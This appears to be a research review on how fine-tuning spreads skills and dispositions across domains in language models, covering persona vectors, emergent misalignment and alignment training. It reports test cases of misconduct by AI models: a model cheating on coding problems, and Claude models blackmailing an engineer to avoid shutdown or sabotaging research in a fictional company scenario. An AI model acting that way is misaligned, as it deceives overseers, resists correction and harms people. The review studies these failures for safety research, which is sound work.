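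One programming problem resembles the case where only C works. The task is to add up the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. The base model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, at least once with a fast method that sorts the numbers first. A model trained on mathematics and code failed every attempt because all the programs it wrote were too slow.

The model may also explain why supervised fine-tuning can do more damage. Reinforcement learning rewards every strategy that reaches the right answer, while imitation trains only the strategies in the demonstrations. If the teacher always uses strategy A, strategy B disappears even where it would work.

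But this model can't prove that only strategy preferences transfer, because it assumes that practice in execution during training has no effect on execution in new problems. It also fixes the list of strategies in advance, so training can't add new ones. The derivation does show that reweighting strategies alone could produce gains on some tasks, losses on others, and either increases or decreases in coverage.

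### From puzzles to mathematics

Maniparambil and colleagues tested more directly what transfers between domains. They trained OLMo3-7B-Instruct-SFT on four kinds of logic puzzle, without any mathematics problems. They first fine-tuned it on correct solutions written by a DeepSeek reasoning model, then trained it on puzzles with reinforcement learning. On 100 very hard mathematics problems, Pass@32 rose from 16% to 23% after fine-tuning and to 29% after reinforcement learning, although Pass@1 stayed below 3%.

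The model used reasoning habits it had learned on puzzles in mathematics. The researchers divided its mathematical reasoning into short passages and trained a classifier to label each as one of nine activities, such as planning, computing or checking. The average number of passages per solution rose from 2.8 before the puzzle training to 19.6 after the imitation stage, and the number of checks rose from 0.1 to 4.0. The model also began to try out hypotheses, about twice per solution, and sometimes to abandon an approach.

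On the mathematics problems, reinforcement learning doubled the average length of the longest unbroken run of setting up, computing and checking. It also reduced hypothesising by 70% and backtracking by 80%. Maniparambil and colleagues suggest that a model that usually picks the right approach to a puzzle gains little from considering alternatives, so training makes it consider them less. The model then misses solutions in hard mathematics, where the first approach often fails.

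To test this, they repeated the reinforcement learning with a bonus for correct solutions that the model from the imitation stage would have been unlikely to produce. Backtracking returned to its earlier level, hypothesising partly recovered, and Pass@32 rose to 36%. The improvement suggests that these habits help, but the solutions themselves provide only weak evidence for it. Sixteen problems were solvable only with the bonus, and just 3 of the 24 successful attempts at them contained the characteristic sequences of hypothesising and backtracking. The bonus may have helped mainly by keeping the model's solutions varied.

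The largest improvement came on an easier test, AIME 2025, before any reinforcement learning. Imitation raised Pass@1 from 9.4% to 27.0%, and reinforcement learning added only 2.6 points. Some of the gain may come from writing much longer solutions. Still, the puzzles contain none of the theorems that these problems require, so the model must already have known enough mathematics to solve them but lacked a productive way to use it.

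### Steering base models to reason

If a base model already has the components of good reasoning, researchers should be able to activate them without training its weights. Venhoff and colleagues tried this with nine pairs of base and reasoning models. They used patterns in each reasoning model's activations to sort sentences from its solutions into 5 to 15 kinds of step. For each kind, they found a direction in the base model that induced it.

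The base model then wrote the solutions with help from its trained counterpart. Wherever the two models preferred different next tokens, the trained model's activations determined which kind of step to induce, and the researchers steered the base model in that direction. They measured how much of the gap in accuracy this closed:

recovery = (steered − base) / (trained − base).

Across three mathematics tests, steering base models on only about 5% to 12% of tokens closed an average of 76% of the performance gap between them and four models trained by reinforcement learning. On GSM8K, steering raised the largest base model's score from 69.5% to 95.5%, close to the trained model's 97.2%. For four distilled models, steering closed an average of only 11% of the gap.

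Recovery depended on steering towards the right kind of step. In two pairs examined further, steering towards a random kind of step cut recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%, and steering in meaningless directions made the base model worse. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use forms of reasoning it already has, while distillation teaches new ones. This agrees with Yue's finding that distillation expands coverage and reinforcement learning usually does not, although the two teams used very different methods.

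However, the trained model provides more than a schedule for steering. It also shows where the base model is about to diverge from it, and the researchers had fitted the steering directions to reproduce the trained model's next tokens at such points. Recovery was also lower on harder tests, at 49% to 60% for the two larger models trained by reinforcement learning. The unrecovered part could reflect new ability or imperfect steering, and the researchers acknowledge the same ambiguity in the low recovery for distilled models. All three tests were in mathematics, so the experiment shows that base models can use these forms of reasoning but not that the forms are general.

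### The part of a skill that travels

The part of a skill that transfers between domains seems to resemble a disposition. Checking a result, dropping a failed approach and looking for an efficient algorithm are all tendencies that a model can apply to almost any problem. Knowing a particular theorem, or calculating reliably with it, helps with far fewer problems. Gandhi found that worked solutions with wrong answers could still teach useful reasoning habits, which also suggests this.

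Habits learned with a skill can also spread to tasks where they do harm. When a user asked for facts about axolotls, Cheng, Huang and colleagues' base model made one correct call to an external tool. The mathematics-trained model could still make that call, but it no longer stopped there. It generated made-up further exchanges and repeated the call, so the grader marked it wrong.

*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (Zouak, Boukhalfa et al., 2026) describes a more severe case. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to imitate counterexamples to false mathematical statements. On a separate set of true theorems, the share it recognised as true then fell from 27% to zero, because it invented counterexamples to them. When asked directly whether each theorem was true, the model declined less, from 36% to 21%. So it had learned to refute true statements as well as false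 ones, most strongly when the prompts resembled those in training.

Reinforcement learning then raised recognition to 65% when only a successful refutation earned a reward, even though all the training statements were still false. A version that gave partial credit for incomplete counterexamples reached only 34%. Both versions refuted half of the false statements, so two models with the same measured skill had very different tendencies outside it. The starting figure of 27% probably understates the original model's ability, since an answer counted only if the model committed to it.

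### Evidence that training also builds skills

The strongest evidence against a purely selective account comes from an experiment in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026), in which the researchers knew everything their model had learned before reinforcement learning. They pretrained a small model from scratch on an artificial language of letters and rewriting rules. One rule might let it replace "ae" with "c", and another "bc" with "a". They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for reducing a long string to the correct single letter. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time would take more than the 256 tokens the model could write.

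On 80 test problems, the pretrained model reached a Pass@1024 of 17.5%, and it solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels. After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems at those levels within 16 attempts. It had learned valid shortcuts of a kind absent from its pretraining data, such as turning "bae" directly into "a" by combining two rules. These shortcuts became common only after about 5,000 rounds of training, once the model had improved at applying single rules. It could make progress at all because 60% of the training problems were short enough to solve without shortcuts.

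Supervised training on the model's own successful attempts worked less well than reinforcement learning. It also produced many shortcuts, but most were invalid, because the model learned to copy every step in a successful attempt, including steps that broke the rules. Reinforcement learning also uses failed attempts, which discourages steps that are more common in them than in successful ones.

Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, to simplify logic circuits. They gave the logical operations invented names so that the model could not rely on rules it already knew, and taught it to simplify one operation at a time. It then solved 39 of 40 problems that fitted within the length limit, but rarely solved longer ones even in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27 of 40 problems at the easiest of the four levels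 beyond the limit and 4 of 40 at the hardest, each within 16 attempts and each using a valid shortcut.

This is acquisition only in a limited sense, because the model built procedures from steps it could already perform, and the length limit was part of what had kept it from solving the problems before. The result also depended on the pretraining data. When the data included many single reductions but few chains of them, the shortcuts never became common.

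Studies disagree about how much a model needs to have seen already for reinforcement learning to teach it to combine skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained with reinforcement learning until they were good at two separate mathematical skills usually failed on problems that required both. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that training on three- to five-part problems helped only if the model had earlier seen worked examples with two parts, even when it could already do each part separately. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in a different artificial task that reinforcement learning could teach a model to combine skills it already had.

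Practice on combined problems seems to carry over to longer ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of linked problems and tested them on chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 69.4% on these chains, compared with 40.3% after ordinary training. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found that, in a number game, models also learned to solve larger problems and to build expressions with structures absent from training. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, but that training on the individual skills may not be enough for the combined tasks.

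These results weaken the claim that skill training only selects among abilities the model already has, but they don't show that newly built skills transfer to very different tasks. The logic-circuit model applied one shortcut that training had never required, correctly simplifying 7 of 9 circuits where it was useful. But like the shortcuts it had practised, this one removes a part of the circuit whose value never changes. Habits of checking and backtracking had transferred much further, from puzzles to olympiad mathematics.

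## The shared directions that carry a disposition

When training a model on bad advice about car maintenance changes how it answers questions about money, something inside the model must connect the two subjects. Researchers try to find a direction in the model's activations that tracks the behaviour, then test whether it also causes the behaviour by steering the model along it.

### OpenAI's comparison before and after training

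Activations are hard to read because each number contributes to many concepts at once. Wang and colleagues therefore used a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few components from a very large set:

a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ.

Here a is the list of activations for one token, each dᵢ is a fixed direction, and fᵢ is the strength of that component. Almost all the strengths are zero for any given token. Researchers call the components features and can often tell what one represents by reading the texts in which it is strongest. The OpenAI team trained the autoencoder on some of GPT-4o's pretraining text and obtained 2.1 million features from the middle layer.

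Researchers asked GPT-4o and nine misaligned versions of it the same 44 questions, then picked 1,000 candidate features based on how much each feature's average strength increased in the misaligned versions. They steered the original GPT-4o along each candidate's direction and kept the ten features that caused the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent.

The strongest of these ten features is the "toxic persona" feature. In pretraining documents, it responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters. In chat data, it responds to jailbreaks that tell the model to adopt a persona. Adding it to GPT-4o's activations made the model answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations suppressed their misalignment. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice and one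 for descriptions of what not to do.

Steering in both directions is better evidence that a feature causes misalignment than an increase in its strength, which could be a harmless side effect of training. But the researchers chose these ten features from 1,000 candidates because steering with them caused misalignment, so selection partly explains the effect in GPT-4o. Stronger evidence is that steering with the same features worked across models trained on different kinds of bad data.

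Written reasoning provides another kind of evidence. After reinforcement learning that rewarded bad advice, the reasoning model o3-mini sometimes referred in its reasoning to personas such as "AntiGPT" or a "bad boy". Models rewarded for correct advice did this much less often.

Measuring the toxic persona feature also detected changes that the test questions missed. The increase in its strength separated all the misaligned models the team examined from all the aligned ones. The feature was already noticeably stronger when 5% of the training data was bad, although the model still gave no misaligned answers. It also grew stronger in the model that had learned to cheat on coding problems but gave no malicious answers on the main test.

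However, no single feature reproduced the behaviour of any fine-tuned model. Steering with the toxic persona feature led to more recommendations of illegal acts but not more factual errors, whereas steering with a satire feature did lead to factual errors. Training on obviously wrong advice strengthened the sarcasm features, and training on subtly wrong advice strengthened one for understatement. These differences help explain why Domingues and colleagues found such different kinds of misconduct in models with the same overall misalignment rate.

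Misaligned models can be repaired quickly with a little good data, which is also consistent with this explanation. The model repaired with correct health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Training on an unrelated subject apparently weakened the general disposition but left more of the original coding habit in place. Some other kinds of misbehaviour had not fully returned to normal after 180 training steps, so the repair was less complete than the main test suggests.

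### Persona vectors

Wang's team needed misaligned models before they could look for the features. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, started instead from a written description of a trait. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, explain the method. A model answers the same questions under two kinds of prompt, one that brings out a trait and one that suppresses it. A second model discards answers that are incoherent or don't show the intended character. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations for the two sets of answers:

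v = h̄⁺ − h̄⁻.

Chen's team extracted persona vectors for evil, flattery and the invention of facts, and steering with them increased or reduced each trait. Researchers also use such vectors to monitor fine-tuning and find harmful training data. Beckmann and Butlin, in *Where is the Mind?* (2026), suggest that persona vectors are "gateway features", which open up broad sets of behaviours that the model's weights already contain.

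If so, the vectors should exist before anyone fine-tunes the model. Moskvoretskii's team looked for them in 17 checkpoints saved during the pretraining of the open model OLMo-3-7B. A base model doesn't reliably follow instructions to be evil, so they described a character called Alex who intends to cause harm, and had the model continue a story in which Alex finds a neighbour's wallet. Persona vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. They may have existed earlier, but the model could not yet write coherently enough for the method to work.

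Vectors from these early versions could still steer the finished assistant, although their cosine similarity to the final direction was only about 0.3. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and close to zero for random ones in a space this large, so the early vectors were rough versions of the later ones.

The traits developed at different rates. The vector for evil reached nearly its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while the one for humour still had little effect at the end of pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that humour takes more linguistic competence, so some dispositions may develop only after a skill does. Most of the results held for a second model, Apertus-8B, but its evil vectors from before 13 trillion tokens of training had almost no effect on the finished assistant.

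### A subspace found before harmful training

Persona vectors are imperfect evidence about character because evil and kind answers contain different words, so the difference between their activations reflects what the model wrote as well as who it was imitating. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, July 2026) avoids this problem by keeping the words the same.

The study used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an assistant model with no harmful fine-tuning. The model first wrote an answer to a question under a neutral prompt. Nadaf then ran the same answer through the model twice, once after a prompt describing the writer as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the writer as cautious. The difference in average activations over the answer is

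δ = h̄(answer | reckless writer) − h̄(answer | cautious writer).

Because the answer is identical, δ mostly reflects what the model has been told about the writer. Nadaf repeated this for 12 questions in each of four domains: medicine, finance, sports and code. For each domain, the four directions that best summarised the differences defined a subspace, just as two directions define a plane.

To compare the subspaces of two domains, let the columns of U₁ and U₂ be their four directions, at right angles and of length one. Their overlap is

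Ω = ¼ ‖U₁ᵀU₂‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. It is 1 if the subspaces coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. Two random four-dimensional subspaces of this model's 5,120-dimensional activations would have an average overlap of 0.00078. The average across pairs of domains was 0.513, or 657 times as large. The model therefore represents a reckless doctor and a reckless programmer in similar ways.

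The shared persona subspace is largely distinct from the shared style subspace, with only 18% of it lying within the latter. Writing style might otherwise have explained the overlap between persona subspaces from different domains, since a reckless writer may also be more casual. Style subspaces overlapped even more between domains, at 0.801, presumably because casual writing differs from formal writing in much the same way whatever the subject.

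Nadaf then tested whether emergent misalignment depends on the persona subspace. During fine-tuning on harmful advice, the model's activations h at three layers became

h′ = h − UUᵀh,

which removes whatever lies within the subspace and leaves the rest unchanged. In the reverse experiment, Nadaf added the persona directions to the activations of the original model, which had received no harmful training.

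| Condition | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on harmful advice | 27.7% |
| Fine-tuning without the persona subspace | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuning without a random subspace of the same size | 27.5% |
| Original model, moderate addition of the persona directions | 5.6% |
| Original model, larger addition | 19.8% |
| Original model, largest addition that kept answers coherent | 45.4% |

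Adding a random direction at the same strength caused no misalignment. Nadaf fixed the persona directions before fine-tuning any model, so these effects can't come from picking directions that happened to work, whereas such selection could partly explain the effects in the OpenAI experiment.

The subspace was less important once a model was already misaligned. Removing it while such a model wrote its answers eliminated only about 36% of the misalignment. Preventing two sets of weight matrices from changing along the subspace during training barely changed misalignment, which was 26.6% compared with 26.7% in an ordinary run. Fine-tuning can apparently activate the same directions through other changes. After Nadaf edited a model's weights to remove the directions, about 97% of the persona subspace re-formed within the space the edit had cleared.

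### What the subspace experiments leave open

Removing the subspace also reduced the model's score for following the harmful training task from 0.902 to zero. The model remained coherent, so the removal had not simply broken it. It may have lost only its tendency to misbehave, or it may have lost the ability to represent a bad character at all, which would also stop it from giving bad advice in one domain. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, partly because the same alignment score measured both the harmful task and the broader misconduct.

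The random control is weaker than it appears because four random directions out of 5,120 carry very little of the model's activity, so removing them should hardly affect anything. A better control would remove an unrelated subspace that the model uses as heavily as the persona directions. Nadaf did repeat the removal after separating the persona directions from the direction associated with being an assistant, and misalignment again fell to zero.

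The results on insecure code are less clear than those on harmful advice. If training examples act as evidence about their author, insecure code should push a model towards malice more than the educational version does. Nadaf measured that push with the log-probability of a misaligned answer a⁺ minus that of an aligned answer a⁻ to the same question q:

M = log P(a⁺ | q) − log P(a⁻ | q).

The first training step on insecure code increased M more than the first step on the educational data did for 69% of 75 question groups, but the difference was only about 7% of the increase common to both. Relative to step size, training on ordinary, harmless conversations raised M more than training on insecure code did. Most of the increase was therefore unrelated to malicious intent.

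When a judge model rated complete answers after 375 training steps, the expected difference had disappeared. The judge rated 1.8% to 5.2% of answers as misaligned after training on insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version. The study provides strong evidence that the subspace can produce misalignment in this model, but much weaker evidence that the model uses it to infer an author's intentions.

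All these results come from one model with 14 billion parameters, which Nadaf fine-tuned only with LoRA. Because the model had already been trained as an assistant, the study can't show whether the persona subspace came from pretraining or post-training. Moskvoretskii's results make pretraining more plausible, though they come from other models and a different method of extracting directions.

Results from related models also make the subspace's role look less general. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code. LoRA training activated a persona direction, and 3.4% of answers were misaligned. With full fine-tuning on the same data, only 0.3% were misaligned, and the assistant version of the model moved away from the persona.

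Drake and Eberstadt also steered models away from the persona direction while fully fine-tuning them on bad medical advice. This increased misalignment from about 19% to 28% in the 32-billion-parameter model and from about 24% to 50% in a 7-billion-parameter model. They attribute the increase to compensation. For example, if a model needs a strength of 3 along the direction to reproduce the training answers and the researchers subtract 2 throughout training, the model has to learn a strength of 5, all of which remains when they stop subtracting. Nadaf's method removes the entire component along the chosen directions, whatever its size, so the model can't compensate in this way.

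### Why training finds the general solution

Fine-tuning can spread bad behaviour through a direction for reckless characters, but it could also have taught the model only to give bad medical advice. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) investigates why the model learns the broader behaviour instead.

After ordinary fine-tuning on bad medical advice, the model gave bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. It still became broadly misaligned when good advice on other subjects was mixed in and only a sixth of the data was bad. When the mix included enough good advice to prevent this, the model hardly learned to give bad medical advice either.

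They obtained a narrow solution by adding a penalty for any change in the model's behaviour on other subjects:

loss = loss on medical answers + β × KL.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the fine-tuned model's probabilities have moved from the original model's, and β sets how heavily training penalises that movement. With a strong enough penalty, the model gave bad answers to up to 65% of medical questions but no misaligned answers to general ones, so it could confine the behaviour to medicine.

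Soligo and colleagues then compared the narrow and general solutions in three ways. They first scaled each learned change up and down to find the size at which it worked best. The general solution had a lower loss on the medical data and usually needed a smaller change to reach it. They next mixed random noise into each solution,

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + ε y,

where x is the learned change, y is noise perpendicular to it, and ε is the amount of noise. The loss of the narrow solution rose faster. Finally, they removed the penalty from narrowly misaligned models and continued training on the medical data. The models became broadly misaligned.

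This last result answers an objection to the first. The narrow solution had to satisfy an extra condition, so its higher loss on the medical data is not surprising. But if the narrow solution had been a stable alternative, a model that had already found it should have stayed there when the condition no longer applied.

A model gives bad medical advice more reliably when it also gives bad advice about everything else. One possible reason is that a narrow model, which gives bad advice only on medical questions, has to distinguish those questions from others. Suppose the general model assigns a probability of 0.9 to the bad answer, and the narrow model does the same when a question is clearly medical. If the narrow model assigns only a 95% probability to a question about jaw pain being medical rather than dental, its probability for the bad answer falls to about 0.86. Its loss, the negative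 logarithm of that probability, is then 0.16, compared with 0.11 for the general model. A serious misclassification would increase the loss much more.

Soligo and colleagues also found that the general direction has more influence in the model's pretraining data. Pretraining evidently made general misalignment a useful concept, but the experiments don't show why that concept includes bad medical advice, crime and world domination. A likely source of this grouping is stories and online discussions in which the same characters do several of these things.

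The same argument doesn't imply that a skill would spread. A constant push in one direction can make every answer more reckless, but it can't supply the correct answer to each of 6,000 different questions. In Venhoff's experiments, steering brought out reasoning steps in base models, but those models could already carry out the steps, and the steering direction had to change from one step to the next.

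### Directions that do not match

In earlier work, Soligo's team found nearly the same misalignment direction in models trained on different datasets, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that the datasets were too alike to show that all emergent misalignment uses a common direction. The datasets consisted of bad medical, financial and sports advice, all written as a user's question and an assistant's recommendation.

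Li's team trained Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct on a wider range of data. The misalignment directions from medical and financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had one of −0.04, no more similar than random directions. In the model trained on medical advice, removing its own misalignment direction reduced misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction increased them to 15.3%.

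Format seems to explain part of the mismatch. The researchers rewrote medical advice as code that gave the same recommendations, and trained a Qwen model on each version. The two directions had a similarity of only 0.46. Rewriting advice and opinions as code, or insecure code as advice, also reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%. Changing the format should have less effect if training selected the same evil character whatever the form of the data.

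Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is fundamentally different from adopting an evil persona. Fine-tuned models gave more evil answers to questions whose activations in the original model were closer to those for the training data. The correlation between distance and evil averaged −0.745 for four models trained on insecure code, but only −0.082 when the researchers instead instructed the original models to be evil. But the correlation under the evil prompt varied widely between models. It was 0.693 for Gemma and −0.663 for Olmo. Olmo's correlation after fine-tuning was about the same, at −0.645, so in at least one model this test does not distinguish a prompted persona from emergent misalignment.

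These results are compatible with Nadaf's shared subspace because the two studies measured different things. Nadaf measured how the original model represents reckless writers, including reckless programmers, while Li's team measured the difference between good and bad answers in models after training. A model can have a general representation of recklessness without every dataset activating it equally, and insecure code seems to activate it rather weakly. Li's results rule out the simplest version of the idea, in which every misaligned model moves along the same direction.

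### Words in the answers and markers in the prompts

Researchers have also traced the broad change to particular words in the training data. Masud and Parvez (2026), in *TAME*, started with a Llama model that had become misaligned through training on bad medical advice. They scored each token y in the training answers by how much fine-tuning had raised its probability:

s = log P_after(y) − log P_before(y).

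The top 5% of tokens accounted for 32% of the total increase. The highest-scoring tokens included few medical terms. Common among them were words that express unjustified confidence, such as "completely", "perfectly" and "safe", and words that play down a risk, such as "unnecessary" and "just".

Masud and Parvez then fine-tuned a small Llama model on the same text but ignored the 40% of tokens with the highest scores in the loss. This reduced misaligned answers from 8.6% to 0.4%, whereas ignoring a random 40% left them at 8.0%. A small Qwen model gave a similar result, although its high scores for confident words mostly reflected how unexpected those words were. The comparison with random tokens somewhat favours the method, because the highest-scoring tokens were also the hardest for the model to predict, so ignoring them removed more than 40% of the training signal.

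The findings fit Wang's result that subtly wrong advice strengthens an understatement feature. Dangerous medical advice contains terms specific to its topic, but its confident tone reflects something about the author and could be the same in advice on any subject.

The piggyback hypothesis, which Zhao, Wu and colleagues proposed in 2026, attributes the spread of bad behaviour to the chat template. Chat models receive every message inside this template, which uses special tokens to mark where the user's and the assistant's turns begin. These tokens appear in every training example, and according to the hypothesis, fine-tuning links the bad behaviour to them. Because the same tokens appear in every other conversation, the behaviour could spread to unrelated questions without the model inferring anything about a character.

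Other experiments confirm that superficial features of a prompt matter. GPT-4o models trained on insecure code were more misaligned when Dubiński and colleagues presented the standard questions as templates for a web application. Li's team found that adding a few random tokens to the end of a question could change the answer's score for evil by more than 50 points out of 100. But the tokens in these experiments were not the chat markers themselves, and the hypothesis specifically predicts that misalignment should spread less if the markers used in training differ from those used afterwards.

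Shared markers can explain why a behaviour appears on new questions, but not why the behaviour changes. A model that had merely attached insecure code to the assistant's marker should write insecure code everywhere, not recommend robbing a bank. The markers alone also cannot explain why fine-tuning on good advice causes no misalignment, since those examples use the same template. The hypothesis works better combined with persona directions, with the markers as one of the places where fine-tuning activates a direction. Even then, the markers would not be essential, because Nadaf produced misalignment in a model that had never been fine-tuned on harmful data.

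### A test for a shared circuit

Two models can represent misalignment in the same direction but compute it in different ways. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (October 2026), Haseeb and Tahir trained three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports advice. They reported that the copies relied on some of the same attention heads, which are small components of a layer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one.

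For each copy, they found a misalignment direction at layer 23. They then transferred the output of one attention head at a time from the fine-tuned copy to the original model, and measured how far this moved the original model's activations towards that direction. Three of the 368 heads ranked in the top five for all three copies. If each top five were chosen at random, the expected number of such heads would be about 0.001.

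The agreement is less surprising than that figure makes it seem, because Haseeb and Tahir calculated all three directions from the same pairs of good and bad answers, which the medical copy had written. The directions would therefore have had something in common even if the copies worked differently.

Their next test avoids this problem. They replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with the original model's while the copy answered nine questions, 16 times each. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers, with an average over ten random sets of heads for comparison.

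| Training data | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
| Financial advice | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
| Sports advice | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

The answers did not become less coherent, and scores on 30 simple mathematics questions changed by at most one. That test is too small to show that the heads matter only for misalignment. Substantial misalignment remained, especially in the medical copy, so these heads can't be the whole mechanism.

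The three shared heads were partly interchangeable. Transferring the heads' outputs from one fine-tuned copy to another, Haseeb and Tahir restored on average between 59% and 119% of the heads' original effect on the receiving copy's preference for misaligned answers. They measured this preference on prewritten answers, so the heads may be less interchangeable when a model writes its own.

The experiment neither supports nor refutes the piggyback hypothesis, because the researchers replaced the heads' outputs at every token and did not test the chat markers separately. All three copies also came from the same model and learned from data in the same advice format, which is where Li's team found the closest agreement between directions. That agreement disappeared for a copy trained on insecure code, which Haseeb and Tahir did not test.

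## When a disposition spreads and when it stays confined

Developers often want good conduct to spread and find that it doesn't. When Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models to be harmless, nearly all the examples were conversations in which the model had no tools. That had been enough for models used mainly for chat. But when researchers gave Claude models access to a fictional company's email, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown. The good conduct Anthropic had trained in chat did not fully carry over to tool use, so narrow fine-tuning shifts dispositions broadly only under some conditions.

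### Training on the test and training on reasons

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated what caused the blackmail and what training would prevent it more generally. They think the safety training left a gap, and the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect of an AI in a dramatic story. For example, in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI had a name other than Claude.

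Their main tests gave the model an opportunity to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table shows how often, on average, Claude Sonnet 4 took the opportunity after fine-tuning on different data.

| Fine-tuning data | Tokens | Misconduct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22 |
| Similar scenarios, answers that avoid misconduct | 30 million | 15 |
| Similar scenarios, answers that also reason about ethics | 30 million | 3 |
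| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1 |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | 1 |

In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the model only talks about it, while in the tests the model itself has to act. Training on the advice data still worked as well as training on 28 times as much data that closely resembled the tests. It also produced the best overall result on an automated audit of many other kinds of misconduct, where training on test-like scenarios had brought no improvement.

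Anthropic's released models show a similar difference. The company trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on test-like scenarios, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no training on such scenarios. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled one.

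Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons in the training data matter more than the actions. The scenario data support this fairly well, because the assistant behaved correctly in both sets and the more effective set contained more ethical reasoning. The advice data are harder to interpret, because the last step in producing them may have improved the advice itself as well as the reasons for it. In that step, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of the character and values it wants Claude to have. Without this rewriting, the misconduct rate was 19%, hardly better than with no training.

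Correct actions may also have had little effect because they taught the model almost nothing new. Claude Sonnet 4 already behaved well in 78% of cases, and the less effective set contained answers that Claude had given without any special prompt. An ordinary assistant is about as likely to refuse to blackmail as a deeply principled one. Another result supports this explanation. Good answers reduced misconduct more when they came after an instruction to stop at nothing, which normally makes misconduct more common. This is inoculation in reverse, because the instruction makes the good answers more surprising.

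### Documents about well-behaved AIs

Anthropic also tried to change how a model predicts AIs will behave before training it to be an assistant. Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on documents about Claude's constitution, mixed with stories about AIs that behave admirably, then fine-tuned it on ordinary conversations. With a large set of these documents, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. None of the stories was about blackmail, and many described just a difficult conversation with a user.

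The improvement persisted after the researchers trained the models for harmlessness with reinforcement learning. But the models did not entirely identify with the character in the documents. They gave different answers when asked what Claude believed and what they themselves believed, and the gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

A similar experiment had a much less encouraging outcome. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes adding midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training. The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents in which a fictional AI chooses to behave well, and a second copy on documents in which the AI chooses to behave badly. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then learned to reason through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and similar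 problems, with no safety training.

The three copies ranked as expected on multiple-choice questions about scenarios like those in the documents. The differences were smaller on textbook questions, which were slightly less like the training data. In realistic conversations, the copy trained on documents about good AIs and the copy trained on documents about bad AIs mostly scored about the same. The first did better on a blackmail test, but the second did better on a broad test of concern for human well-being. On agentic tasks, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

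The amount of data can't explain why Anthropic had more success, since it saw a clear effect from 14 million tokens of stories, while OpenAI used about 340 million tokens of documents. OpenAI's documents also explained why the AI had made its choice, so including reasons is not enough. Part of the disagreement may come from the tests, since OpenAI's documents about good AIs did help on blackmail, where Anthropic reports its largest improvement.

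The training that came after the documents is a more likely explanation. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a specification of their intended behaviour, then fine-tuned them on examples of good behaviour. Models given identical fine-tuning could adopt different values if their documents described different specifications, so the documents evidently affected what each model learned from the later examples. OpenAI's models had no later examples of good conduct, whereas Anthropic's went through reinforcement learning that rewarded it.

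OpenAI also found that models trained on either set of documents scored at least as high on every conversation test as models trained on neither. Its researchers hypothesize that training on documents about alignment failures of any kind makes the subject more prominent to the model, so later training improves its conduct more efficiently. If they are right, the subject of the documents mattered more than what the fictional AI chose.

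Anthropic's success with documents and advice did not solve the general problem. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general assessment, not a measurement, but Lindsey is a researcher at Anthropic, which had by then used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on every new model since Opus 4.5.

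But training aimed at a test can also improve behaviour outside it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents designed training methods to reduce ten problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for and in multi-turn audits. The agents worked on one problem at a time but had to improve several benchmarks for it at once, which may have ruled out fixes that worked only on a particular test.

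### One line for each pair of domains

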